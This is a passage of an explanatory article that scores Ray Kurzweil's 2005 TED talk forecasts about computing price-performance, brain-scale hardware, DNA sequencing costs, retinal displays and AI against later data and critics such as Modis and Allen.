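# Ray Kurzweil's 2005 TED talk "The accelerating power of technology" and how its forecasts have fared

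## What Kurzweil said in 2005 and how the talk spread

In February 2005, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a 23-minute talk at TED, an annual conference of short lectures that then met in Monterey, California. In *The accelerating power of technology*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that information technology improves exponentially, and that people who expect steady progress will badly underestimate what is coming. On this basis, he made forecasts for 2010, the 2020s and 2029 about computers, artificial intelligence, the brain, medicine and manufacturing. The deadline for the 2010 forecasts passed long ago, while the forecasts for the 2020s have three years left.

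Kurzweil had been an inventor for about three decades when he gave the talk. TED's profile credits him with the first software for recognizing printed text, the first print-to-speech system for the blind and the first synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. He told the audience that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail from bad timing, so an inventor has to design for the world that will exist when the product is ready. By 2005 he had ten people gathering data on technology trends. His 652-page book *The Singularity Is Near*, published seven months after the talk, in September 2005, made the same case.

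### Exponential growth and how to read it

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In *I, Robot* (2009), a Newsweek profile of Kurzweil, Daniel Lyons compared the series 1-2-3-4-5 with the series 1-2-4-8-16. At the tenth step, the first series reaches 10 and the second reaches 512.

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If it is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years, so small differences in T matter a great deal over long periods. Over the 24 years from the talk to 2029, a doubling time of one year gives growth by a factor of about 17 million, while a doubling time of two years gives a factor of 4,096. A quantity that Kurzweil expected to double every year could therefore grow exponentially at half that speed and be thousands of times smaller in 2029 than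 he forecast.

Exponential growth also looks unimpressive early on. Kurzweil's favorite example was the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA. A project whose output doubles every year seems hopeless when it is 1 percent complete, but it needs only seven more doublings to finish.

Kurzweil showed most of his data on logarithmic charts, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value, usually by ten, instead of adding a fixed amount. Exponential growth appears on such a chart as a straight line. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter, as Kurzweil believed was happening in computing.

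Kurzweil's usual measure was price-performance, meaning how much computing (or other capacity) a fixed sum of money buys. When price-performance doubles, the price of a given amount of computing halves. Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treated it as one episode in a longer history, which he explained with his thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He presented this thesis in the talk without using the name he gave it elsewhere, the law of accelerating returns.

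### The forecasts

Kurzweil would not guess Google's share price or the winning wireless standard three years ahead. But he called the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, of sequencing one base pair of DNA in 2012 and of sending a megabyte wirelessly in 2014 "very predictable", though he gave no figure for any of them. He compared technology to a gas, whose overall behavior physicists can predict accurately even though nobody can say what one molecule will do.

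That comparison supports forecasts about totals and averages, but many of the talk's forecasts are about specific outcomes. Whether people would have images written onto their retinas by 2010 depended on particular products, companies and buyers, which correspond to the single molecules in his comparison, so the devices could fail to arrive even if the trends held.

| Period | What Kurzweil forecast | How he worded the date |
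|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Computers disappear, becoming small enough to sit in clothing and the surroundings | "By 2010" |
| 2010 | Devices write images directly to the retina, for full-immersion virtual reality and augmented reality | Follows "By 2010", with no date of its own |
| 2010 | People interact with virtual personalities | Follows "By 2010", with no date of its own |
| 2010s | Transistor features shrink to a few atoms across and Moore's law ends, with three-dimensional molecular circuits ready well before then | "By the teen years" |
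| About 2020 | Robotic red and white blood cells, after designs by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas | "2020-circa scenarios" |
| 2020s | $1,000 of computing matches the human brain in raw capacity | "in the 2020s" |
| 2020s | Scientists reverse-engineer the human brain, working out how it computes in enough detail to model it | "by the 2020s" |
| 2020s | Nanotechnology makes almost anything people need from information and very cheap raw materials | "in the 2020s" |
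| 2029 | Price-performance, capacity and bandwidth stand 2^25 times higher | "if we go to 2029" |
| 2029 | The reverse-engineering of the brain is complete, and $1,000 of computing far exceeds the brain's raw capacity | Same scenario |
| 2029 | Computers combine human powers of recognition with machine analysis, memory and rapid sharing of knowledge | Same scenario |
| 2029 | Nanobots (hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller) work in the body and the brain, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and expand human intelligence | Same scenario |

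Kurzweil gave no date for two other forecasts. He showed a system that translated between languages and said it would become a routine feature of cell phones. He also predicted that life expectancy would "move up very rapidly" in the years ahead.

The end of 2029 is a fairer deadline for "by the 2020s" than 2020, though the phrase strictly means 2020. Near the end of the talk, Kurzweil included the completed reverse-engineering of the brain in his picture of 2029.

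### What he did not say

Several ideas that people associate with Kurzweil are missing from the talk. He never said "singularity", his term for the profound transformation of human life that his book places in 2045. He also did not mention the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, or use the phrase "human-level AI". He came closest in the line about computers in 2029 combining human and machine strengths, where the transcript has "pan-recognition", almost certainly a mishearing of "pattern recognition". He gave no figure for future lifespans, only a life expectancy of 37 in 1800.

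TED's description of the talk has probably caused some of the confusion. Its page says Kurzweil explains why, by the 2020s, "nanobots will be operating your consciousness". Kurzweil did not say that. In his 2029 scenario, people could choose to use nanobots in the brain that would interact with neurons, block signals from the real senses and replace them with signals from a virtual environment. TED's Japanese page also gives an earlier date, 2020. An early upload of the talk to the video site Dailymotion had a milder summary, which described a sharp rise in computing capability, robotics and life expectancy within 15 years.

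Kurzweil's wording changed between lectures in 2005, so quotations from his other talks are a poor guide to what he said at TED. Speaking in November at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute in New York, Kurzweil (2005) said in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* that computers would "start to disappear" by 2010, a softer claim than the one he had made at TED. Other claims were bolder than before. He expected $1,000 of computing to equal the brain by 2020, thought medicine would overcome within 15 years the diseases that kill 95 percent of people, and predicted a billionfold gain in information technology over 25 years. The TED figure of 2^25, about 34 million, assumes annual doubling over the same period, whereas a billionfold gain requires doubling every ten months.

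### How the talk spread

Kurzweil had been developing versions of his TED lecture for years. *Accelerating Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002), from a talk in March 2002, already described the chart of 49 historic computers that he showed in Monterey. On 23 September 2005, after TED, he made the same argument to 650 people at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organization that promotes long-term thinking. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a write-up of that evening, includes the same predictions of computers disappearing by 2010 and of nanobots in the nervous system, which it dates to 2030. He gave a similar lecture that month at the Accelerating Change conference, which reached listeners through IT Conversations' *Podcasts* (2005).

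The TED recording reached far more people, though not at once. TheTVDB's *The accelerating power of technology* (2016), an entry in a catalogue of video series, dates the YouTube release to 12 January 2007, almost two years after the event. A transcript site last updated in January 2020 showed 2,876,494 views, and a later, undated count on TED's own page was 3,038,440, so nearly all of those views came by January 2020, when the forecasts for the 2020s still lay ahead. The counts don't show how many people watched to the end.

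The talk spread a little further through translation and teaching. TED offers it in Japanese, a Hong Kong university library lists it among its teaching resources, and a Chinese-language site for learners of English uses it as a lesson, which has 2,850 views.

*Get ready for hybrid thinking* (Kurzweil, 2014), a later TED talk, was more popular, with 3,548,296 views on the same transcript site. Kurzweil spoke mainly outside TED. Lyons reported in 2009 that he gave 70 speeches a year at $30,000 each. Kurzweil wrote to Newsweek to complain of numerous inaccuracies in the article, but he did not dispute those numbers in the letter.

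In 2009 Kurzweil also unveiled Singularity University, which began as a nine-week summer program on fast-moving technologies. Sittingo's *Ray Kurzweil*, a list of his filmed lectures, includes the announcement. Lyons traced the school to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation, read it, contacted Kurzweil and proposed the university.

Others also attribute Kurzweil's influence to his books. Penguin, his British publisher, credits *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* with inspiring several films, hundreds of books and thousands of articles. His official biography, *Ray Kurzweil*, lists TED as one of a dozen venues where he has spoken. Richard Foster, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations meeting, told members that *The Singularity Is Near* was in its fourth printing two months after publication.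 The talk had a large audience, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the book.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts as loosely worded as these can look right or wrong depending on who reads them. Newsweek's 2009 profile listed earlier forecasts by Kurzweil and marked as false his 1999 book's prediction that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. Kurzweil replied that it was true, counting devices in shirt pockets and on belt loops, and iPod nanos that people wore as pins.

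Settling the terms before looking at the outcome helps to avoid arguments of this kind. The first step is to fix the exact wording and the latest date it allows. Each claim then gets a literal reading and a generous one, which takes the words in the loosest sense their author could fairly defend.

It also matters whether the claim was already true in 2005. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that displays projecting images into the retina already existed and that the army had technology of this type. A working prototype in 2010 would therefore prove nothing, since his forecast only makes sense as a claim about ordinary use. Only then does a forecast get one of five verdicts:

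- Came true: the literal reading held by the date.
- Came true late: the literal reading held, but only after the date.
- Partly true: only the generous reading held, or only some parts of a compound claim did.
- False: the date has passed and neither reading has held.
- Not yet due: the date still lies ahead.

Following up on remarks by the singer Bono, who had also spoken at the conference, Kurzweil said that 500 million people in East Asia and the Pacific had lived in poverty in 1990, and that the World Bank projected fewer than 20 million by 2011. He may have misquoted the date, because the long-run poverty scenario in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects 2005* (2005) runs to 2015, the deadline for the United Nations goal of halving extreme poverty.

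The claim was not yet true when Kurzweil made it. The Bank had counted 284 million people in the region living on less than $1 a day in 2001, according to USINFO's *Global Poverty Reduction Results Uneven, World Bank Reports* (2004). The World Bank's *Regional Poverty Estimates* (2022), which use a later poverty line of $1.90 a day, put the number at 161 million in 2011, 42 million in 2015 and 18 million in 2019. This is a harder test than the one Kurzweil had in mind, because 977 million people were poor by the later line in 1990, nearly twice his figure. Even so, the number had fallen below 20 million, as projected, by 2019, eight years after the date he gave and four years after the one the Bank probably meant.

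## Checking the exponential trends

The forecasts in the talk depend on the law of accelerating returns, which Kurzweil illustrated with examples from biology and technology. DNA took billions of years to evolve, but the body plans of animals later appeared within about 10 million years. Humans then made tools, and each generation of tools helped people make the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers with pen and paper, and now they use computers to design new ones.

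Kurzweil supported the law with two charts. The first, on a logarithmic scale, showed major events in biological and technological history coming closer together along a straight line. To answer the suspicion that he had chosen events to fit the line, he added 15 lists of milestones from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. They formed the same line, a little thicker. The second chart plotted the price-performance of 49 computers. Its doubling time fell from three years in 1900 to two years in the middle of the century and one year by 2005.

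This growth had continued through five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over. Kurzweil expected the same to happen again, because researchers look for a successor when a technology nears its limit. Nobody could say which project would succeed, but he thought the combined result was predictable, like the behavior of a gas.

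The annual doubling had three components. A dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and 10 million in 2002, so the price of a transistor halved roughly every 18 months. Smaller transistors also switched faster, so the price of one transistor cycle halved every 1.1 years. Better processor design shortened the halving time to a year. But Rieber and a co-author found in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, the year before Kurzweil spoke. Kurzweil's 2005 book still showed them rising until 2016, based on a 2002 industry projection.

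### How much computing a dollar buys

Kurzweil's factor of 2^25 for 2029, about 33.6 million, is twice what even annual doubling would give in the 24 years after the talk.

In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil gave a slower rate, with price-performance doubling "about every sixteen months". He also wrote that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The two figures are consistent, since 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years. Annual doubling would have given a factor of 262,144, about 23 times as large.

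Independent measurements show even slower growth. The research institute Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. That doubling time is quite uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covered a longer period, using data on 102 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) for data centers, released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, and by 31.3 percent for the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. Those rates imply doubling times of about 2 and 2.5 years. Epoch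 AI's earlier analysis of a broader set of chips, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, gave similar doubling times of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

| Doubling time | Growth from 2005 to 2029 | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16.8 million | Kurzweil in 2005 |
| 16 months | 262,144 | Kurzweil in 2024 |
| About 20 months | About 18,000 | Epoch AI, AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
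| 24 months | 4,096 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit arithmetic |
| 30 months | About 780 | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit arithmetic |

The 24-month row best summarizes the independent data. Kurzweil's 2024 figure is higher partly because he plots the best machine available at each date. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their launch prices for inflation, but doing so would shorten their doubling times only slightly.

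Kurzweil was about right on how fast computing power per dollar was growing in 2005. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that it had recently been growing tenfold every 3.5 years, which is close to annual doubling. But he was wrong to expect that pace to continue or increase. A former chip designer made the same point in a discussion of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). By the designer's count, a hundredfold gain took six years up to 2003, the next took nine years, and the one after that took eleven. The doubling time lengthened from about 11 months to 16 and then to 20, whereas Kurzweil's chart showed it shortening.

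The post defended Kurzweil's curve on the grounds that studies of recent years capture only one technology, which slows as it matures, and that a new one will restore the older trend. Its fit to the chart implied a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, shrinking every year. At that rate, price-performance would have risen almost eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI measured a 2.5-fold rise, although its figures are averages across all sales and the chart uses the best machines.

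The 2029 forecast is not yet due but will almost certainly prove false. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a gain of 11,200-fold. Reaching 2^25 by 2029 would require a further 3,000-fold gain in six years, or a doubling every six months. His looser forecast, "millions of times more powerful", would also fail at any of the measured rates.

The recent data also weaken the comparison with a gas. Physicists can predict how a gas behaves because it contains an enormous number of molecules, each with little effect on the whole, but Nvidia alone sells over 90 percent of data-center GPUs. In Epoch AI's data, price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A smooth curve is a poor guide to any particular year when one company's product cycle and profit margin can move the total this much.

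### Falling prices and the memory shortage

Kurzweil also said that information technology was getting 40 to 50 percent cheaper every year. Epoch AI's growth rate corresponds to a price drop of about 33 percent a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' rates correspond to drops of 24 to 29 percent.

Memory has done much worse. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory on Nvidia's chips per dollar of purchase price grew by only 9 percent a year, doubling about every eight years. The slowdown began long ago. Rieber reported that the main type of computer memory took four years, from 2006 to 2010, to double its capacity per chip. Hard drives got cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

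In 2026 orders for AI data centers made memory scarce, and electronics became more expensive. In December, Android Authority reported that the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 percent in 2026. That figure overstates the increase for individual models, because manufacturers are also making fewer cheap phones, and one bad year does not end a long trend. But Kurzweil had dismissed economists' worries about demand by pointing out that spending on information technology had grown by 28 percent a year for 50 years, and in 2026 demand grew faster than memory makers could meet it.

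### Transistors and three-dimensional chips

Kurzweil expected transistor features to be a few atoms wide "by the teen years" and then stop shrinking. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said shrinking would end around 2020, with features of about four nanometers, or 20 carbon atoms.

Transistors kept shrinking after that date. Nvidia's data-center chips went from a 90-nanometer manufacturing process to one that its supplier TSMC calls 4NP, and TSMC began mass production of "2-nanometer" chips in late 2025. These names no longer measure any part of the chip. Neighboring transistors are still tens of nanometers apart, well over a hundred atoms. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still wrote that transistors would reach their physical limits in the future.

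Kurzweil predicted "three-dimensional, self-organizing molecular circuits", which have not reached the market. In the 2010s, manufacturers did start stacking conventional silicon. They began selling flash storage with layered cells in 2013, and from 2016 Nvidia used high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Most processors still have a single layer of transistors. The forecast is partly true, because stacked silicon counts as three-dimensional circuitry on a generous reading.

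### The brain's capacity for $1,000

In the talk, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match the human brain in the 2020s, but he gave no figure for the brain. In the Computer History Museum interview, he estimated it at 10^16 calculations per second, which he considered conservative. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2019, but it did not. Honigmann, reviewing the 2024 book in *The Spectator*, gave a figure of 48 billion computations per second for a dollar. At that rate, $1,000 buys 4.8 × 10^13, about 1/200 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

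The estimate is very uncertain. A common method multiplies the number of neurons (86 billion) by the connections per neuron (1,000) and the signals per second (200), which gives about 1.7 × 10^16. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* objected that the effective rate is probably below 10 signals a second, which would cut the total at least twentyfold. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith used methods of this kind to get a range of 10^13 to 10^17, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough.

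Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or about 840 trillion of the much less precise 8-bit operations used in AI. Per $1,000, that is about 5 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second or 4 × 10^14 8-bit operations. The 8-bit figure is about 1/24 of Kurzweil's estimate and a little under half of Carlsmith's.

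The forecast is not yet due. If price-performance keeps growing by 49 percent a year, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at the end of 2029. The forecast would then be right by Carlsmith's estimate but not by Kurzweil's own. This is a peak speed, and a computer that moves data slowly between memory and processor may achieve much less.

### The cost of reading DNA

DNA sequencing supports Kurzweil's approach best, but it also shows how inaccurate a smooth curve can be in a given year. He said that reading one base pair, a single letter of DNA, cost $10 in 1990, a cent in 2000 and under a tenth of a cent in 2005. He called the 2012 cost very predictable.

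The US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks costs at the sequencing centers it funds, recorded a cost of about $974 per million bases in January 2005, in line with Kurzweil's figure. Annual halving would have reduced this to $7.60 by January 2012, but the actual cost was about 9 cents, some 80 times lower. Costs fell sharply after new machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once came into use around 2008.

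Progress then slowed. By May 2022 the cost was about 0.6 cents per million bases, close to what annual halving since 2005 would have given. A straight line drawn on a logarithmic chart in 2005 would therefore have put the cost far too high for 2012 and about right for 2022. Since Kurzweil named no price, the claim is partly true. Costs fell exponentially over the long run, but the 2012 cost could not have been predicted from the trend.

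### The milestone lists

The evidence that the law of accelerating returns applies to evolution in general is much weaker than the evidence on computing. It rests mainly on the chart of 15 lists, most of which the physicist Theodore Modis collected. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Modis explained that he had assembled 14 sets of milestones for two articles of his own. He had looked for independent sources but only partly succeeded. One set came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole period with its own dates.

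According to Modis, Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of 13 of the others. An average cannot confirm the data it is calculated from, so Kurzweil was wrong to treat the lists as 15 separate confirmations when he told the TED audience that their compilers "were not trying to make my point".

Another, simpler explanation for the crowding is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggested that this alone could produce the pattern. Kurzweil answered the charge of selecting events by using other people's lists, which addresses his own bias but not one that everyone who makes such a list is likely to share.

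### Whether growth levels off

Modis's other objection was that exponential growth never lasts. In nature, he argued, growth follows an S-curve, or logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The growth rate depends on both the growth so far and the room left below the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculated that the two differ by 15 percent once growth reaches 13 percent of the ceiling. He also rejected Kurzweil's remark that exponential growth "explodes" at the knee of the curve. An exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves with the scale of the chart.

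Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) similarly argues that computation in general keeps growing exponentially across a cascade of S-curves. Modis replied that such a cascade is part of a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Kurzweil agreed that ultimate limits exist, but thought them too distant to matter before the singularity.

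Modis is right in principle, but his own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will stop. In 2012 he expected transistor counts to grow by less than a factor of eight before leveling off. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion transistors, which puts his limit below 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, released in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population for some time, but about two-thirds of the world was online by 2024.

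Modis's criticism of the milestone chart has held up better. Extending the chart as an exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. An S-curve put the next milestone in about 2033. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counted none of the three exponential milestones as having appeared. The test depends on his judgment of what ranks with the arrival of the internet, and somebody else might count recent advances in AI. Kurzweil's argument has never depended on infinite change, and he wrote in 2024 that exponential growth does not imply it.

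### Whether software keeps up with hardware

Even perfect hardware forecasts would not show that computers will become intelligent. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level intelligence also requires software that nobody knows how to write. They doubted that software would improve as fast as chips. They argued that research into how the brain thinks would not supply the missing knowledge on schedule either, because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. They also cautioned that past trends might not continue.

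Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He compared his law to thermodynamics, which is reliable even though it emerges from many unpredictable events. As an example of software outpacing hardware, he noted that the time needed to solve a production-planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. He also argued that the genome limits the brain's complexity, because its design has to fit into a modest amount of genetic information.

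The planning example proves that software can improve enormously on a problem that mathematicians had already defined precisely, but Allen and Greaves were asking about abilities that nobody could specify. The genome argument is also weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions can produce a structure that is very hard to understand.

Allen and Greaves's objection left out the possibility of training large neural networks on data. Developers have since built capable AI this way, using extra computing power to produce better software without having to write the rules or copy the brain. Hardware therefore mattered more than Allen and Greaves expected, though Kurzweil had described a different route at TED, in which the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain.

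## Checking the forecasts for computers in 2010 and AI in 2029

### The 2010 scenario

Kurzweil described 2010 in four sentences near the end of the talk, beginning with "By 2010 computers will disappear." He had used versions of this passage for years, and the date kept getting later. In his March 2002 talk, he predicted that computers would disappear by 2009. In slides for a lecture the following month, *Technology in the 21st Century* (Kurzweil, 2002), he changed the date to 2010. The year after the TED talk, he expected images on the retina "early in the next decade" (Kurzweil, 2006).

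These other versions clarify what he meant. Eyeglasses and contact lenses would project the images, so people would no longer carry screens around. Virtual personalities would be "a primary interface" to computers and would be less intelligent than people. *The Future of Intelligent Technology and Its Impact on Disabilities* (Kurzweil, 2003) gives the example of Ramona, an avatar that greeted visitors to his website.

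The passage is about everyday life, so each part, read literally, requires ordinary people to use the technology routinely. A generous reading requires only an established consumer product that comes close.

| Part of the forecast | Literal reading | Generous reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into clothing and surroundings | Not true in 2010 or 2026 | True in 2010 and 2026, but largely true in 2005 too | Partly true |
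| Devices write images directly to the retina | Not true in 2010 or 2026 | Not true in 2010 or 2026 | False |
| Full-immersion virtual reality | Not true in 2010 or 2026 | Not true in 2010, true by 2026 | Partly true |
| People interact with virtual personalities | Not true in 2010, true by 2026 | True in 2010 and 2026, but simple chatbots existed before 2005 | Came true late |

The science journalist John Rennie criticized the first part in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, December 2010). He accepted that Kurzweil had not meant that every computer would vanish, and that smartphones and iPads were everywhere. But similar products were already on sale in 2005. Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows in 2000 and 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones came out in 2002. Rennie argued that, on the generous reading, the computer had already disappeared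 by the time of the talk, and much of the audience may have had its replacement in their pockets. In his view, this left only a forecast that digital devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular.

In *Prediction*, a post for MIT's alumni association, Marcott (2010) quoted Chris Grayson, a commenter on TED's forum who defended Kurzweil. Grayson pointed out that when Kurzweil spoke, the iPhone did not exist, no multi-touch products were on the market and augmented reality was still speculative. Researchers at the University of Washington had since built a contact lens with a light-emitting display. Grayson was willing to forgive a delay of a year or two in such products reaching consumers.

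Grayson was right that phones changed a great deal after 2005, but instead of disappearing, they became the computers people look at most. The year or two he allowed for the contact lens passed long ago.

Kurzweil began his reply to Rennie by objecting to the word "foolproof", and he emphasized the point. Rennie had never used the word. The magazine admitted on 30 December 2010 that an editor had inserted it by mistake after Rennie reviewed the text.

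Kurzweil (2010) defended the forecast more fully in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, an October essay that graded the almost identical 2010 scenario in his 2005 book. He marked the claim about embedded computers as correct, reporting that manufacturers had shipped 3.8 billion embedded microprocessors in 2009 and that a typical home contained 30 to 100 of them. This is good evidence that computers were embedded in people's surroundings, though he gave no 2005 figures to show how much had changed. The evidence for clothing was weaker. He cited market researcher VDC Research's figure of about 25 million processors embedded in clothing in 2009, but elsewhere in the essay his examples of computers embedded in clothing included jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

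Kurzweil rated his forecast of retinal displays "essentially correct". He conceded that they were not yet common but thought they probably would be within a couple of years. They are still uncommon sixteen years later. Most headsets put a small screen and a lens in front of each eye. If that counted as writing to the retina, the forecast would already have been true when he made it, because such headsets were on sale then.

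Kurzweil forecast virtual reality for all the senses by 2029, so his 2010 forecast can fairly be judged on sight and sound alone. In 2010 he cited as evidence Microsoft's Kinect, which tracks a player's movements, and three-dimensional television. Neither surrounds the user with a virtual world. Headsets that do so reasonably well went on general sale in 2016, and most people still don't use one. Augmented reality arrived sooner, in phone apps that added labels to the camera's view.

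Kurzweil gave his forecast of virtual personalities a lower grade, "partially correct," because they were experimental. Apple added its voice assistant Siri to the iPhone the next year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots far more capable than Ramona was.

### The translating phone

Kurzweil's undated forecast that speech translation would become a routine feature of cell phones came true. Apple and Google now include speech translation in their phone software, and some phones can translate during a call.

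His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, had predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009. In his 2010 essay Kurzweil defended this prediction by pointing to Jibbigo, an iPhone app that began translating speech between Spanish and English in October 2009, though he admitted that how common such translation was could be debated. An app released about two months before the end of the year is weak evidence of common use. The delay matters because Kurzweil had taken up forecasting to time his own inventions. Rennie noted that a business could be in trouble if it had relied on speech translation becoming widespread on Kurzweil's schedule.

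### Why scores for his 1999 book differ

The 1999 book contains a separate set of forecasts, and people who have graded them disagree widely about their accuracy. Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and graded 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He reported this as 86 percent right. Nine months earlier he had counted only 108 forecasts in the same book and put 94 percent of them in the top two grades. Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 forecasts, and they found about as many right as wrong. For the book's 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and found more than half strongly wrong. They agreed completely on only five, all false and all about virtual reality. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent.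 Some of the gap reflects the dates, since forecasting 20 years ahead is harder than forecasting ten. Much of the rest comes from wording. A commenter on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that Armstrong and Kurzweil had divided the text into forecasts differently, and that "X is Y" can mean anything from "always" to "at least once". Kurzweil chose the weak sense when he defended his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye, saying he had never claimed they would be common. The commenter added that unclear writing can lower a score unfairly, because most misreadings of a forecast will turn out false. The volunteers' results are the most useful of these scores, since Kurzweil was grading himself and counted some things that had not happened yet.

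### Human and machine strengths in 2026

Kurzweil expected computers in 2029 to combine human powers of recognition with the existing strengths of machines: analytic thinking, accurate memory and rapid sharing of knowledge.

AI has advanced furthest in analytic thinking. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported rapid progress on practical work (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for the best public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6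 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for work with checkable answers. Because the models fail half the time on tasks of that length, someone also needs to check their work.

Recognition is less reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Even so, the main remaining weakness is in recognition, the human ability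 that Kurzweil expected machines to acquire.

Of the other two strengths, sharing knowledge quickly is the clearer match. A developer can copy a trained model onto thousands of machines, which gives them all the same knowledge at once. Accurate memory is more doubtful, because models still make up facts, though they can look things up.

The 2029 forecast is not yet due. Read generously, it has already come true, since the best models combine broad recognition of language and images with exceptional analysis. The literal reading requires them to see as dependably as people do. They do not yet, and three years remain.

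### Where the software came from

In the talk, Kurzweil said we would get the software from brain scanning. He said that the resolution of scans was doubling every year and that researchers had already turned the data into working models of about 15 of the brain's several hundred regions. He mentioned cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's worry that human intelligence might not be great enough to understand itself, and replied that the existing models showed otherwise. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he made the same argument in his 2005 book, where he expected the ability to model the brain to follow closely behind the scanning tools and data.

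Developers built today's AI differently. A large language model starts as a network of simple units joined by connections of random strength. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in huge amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, because these improve its predictions.

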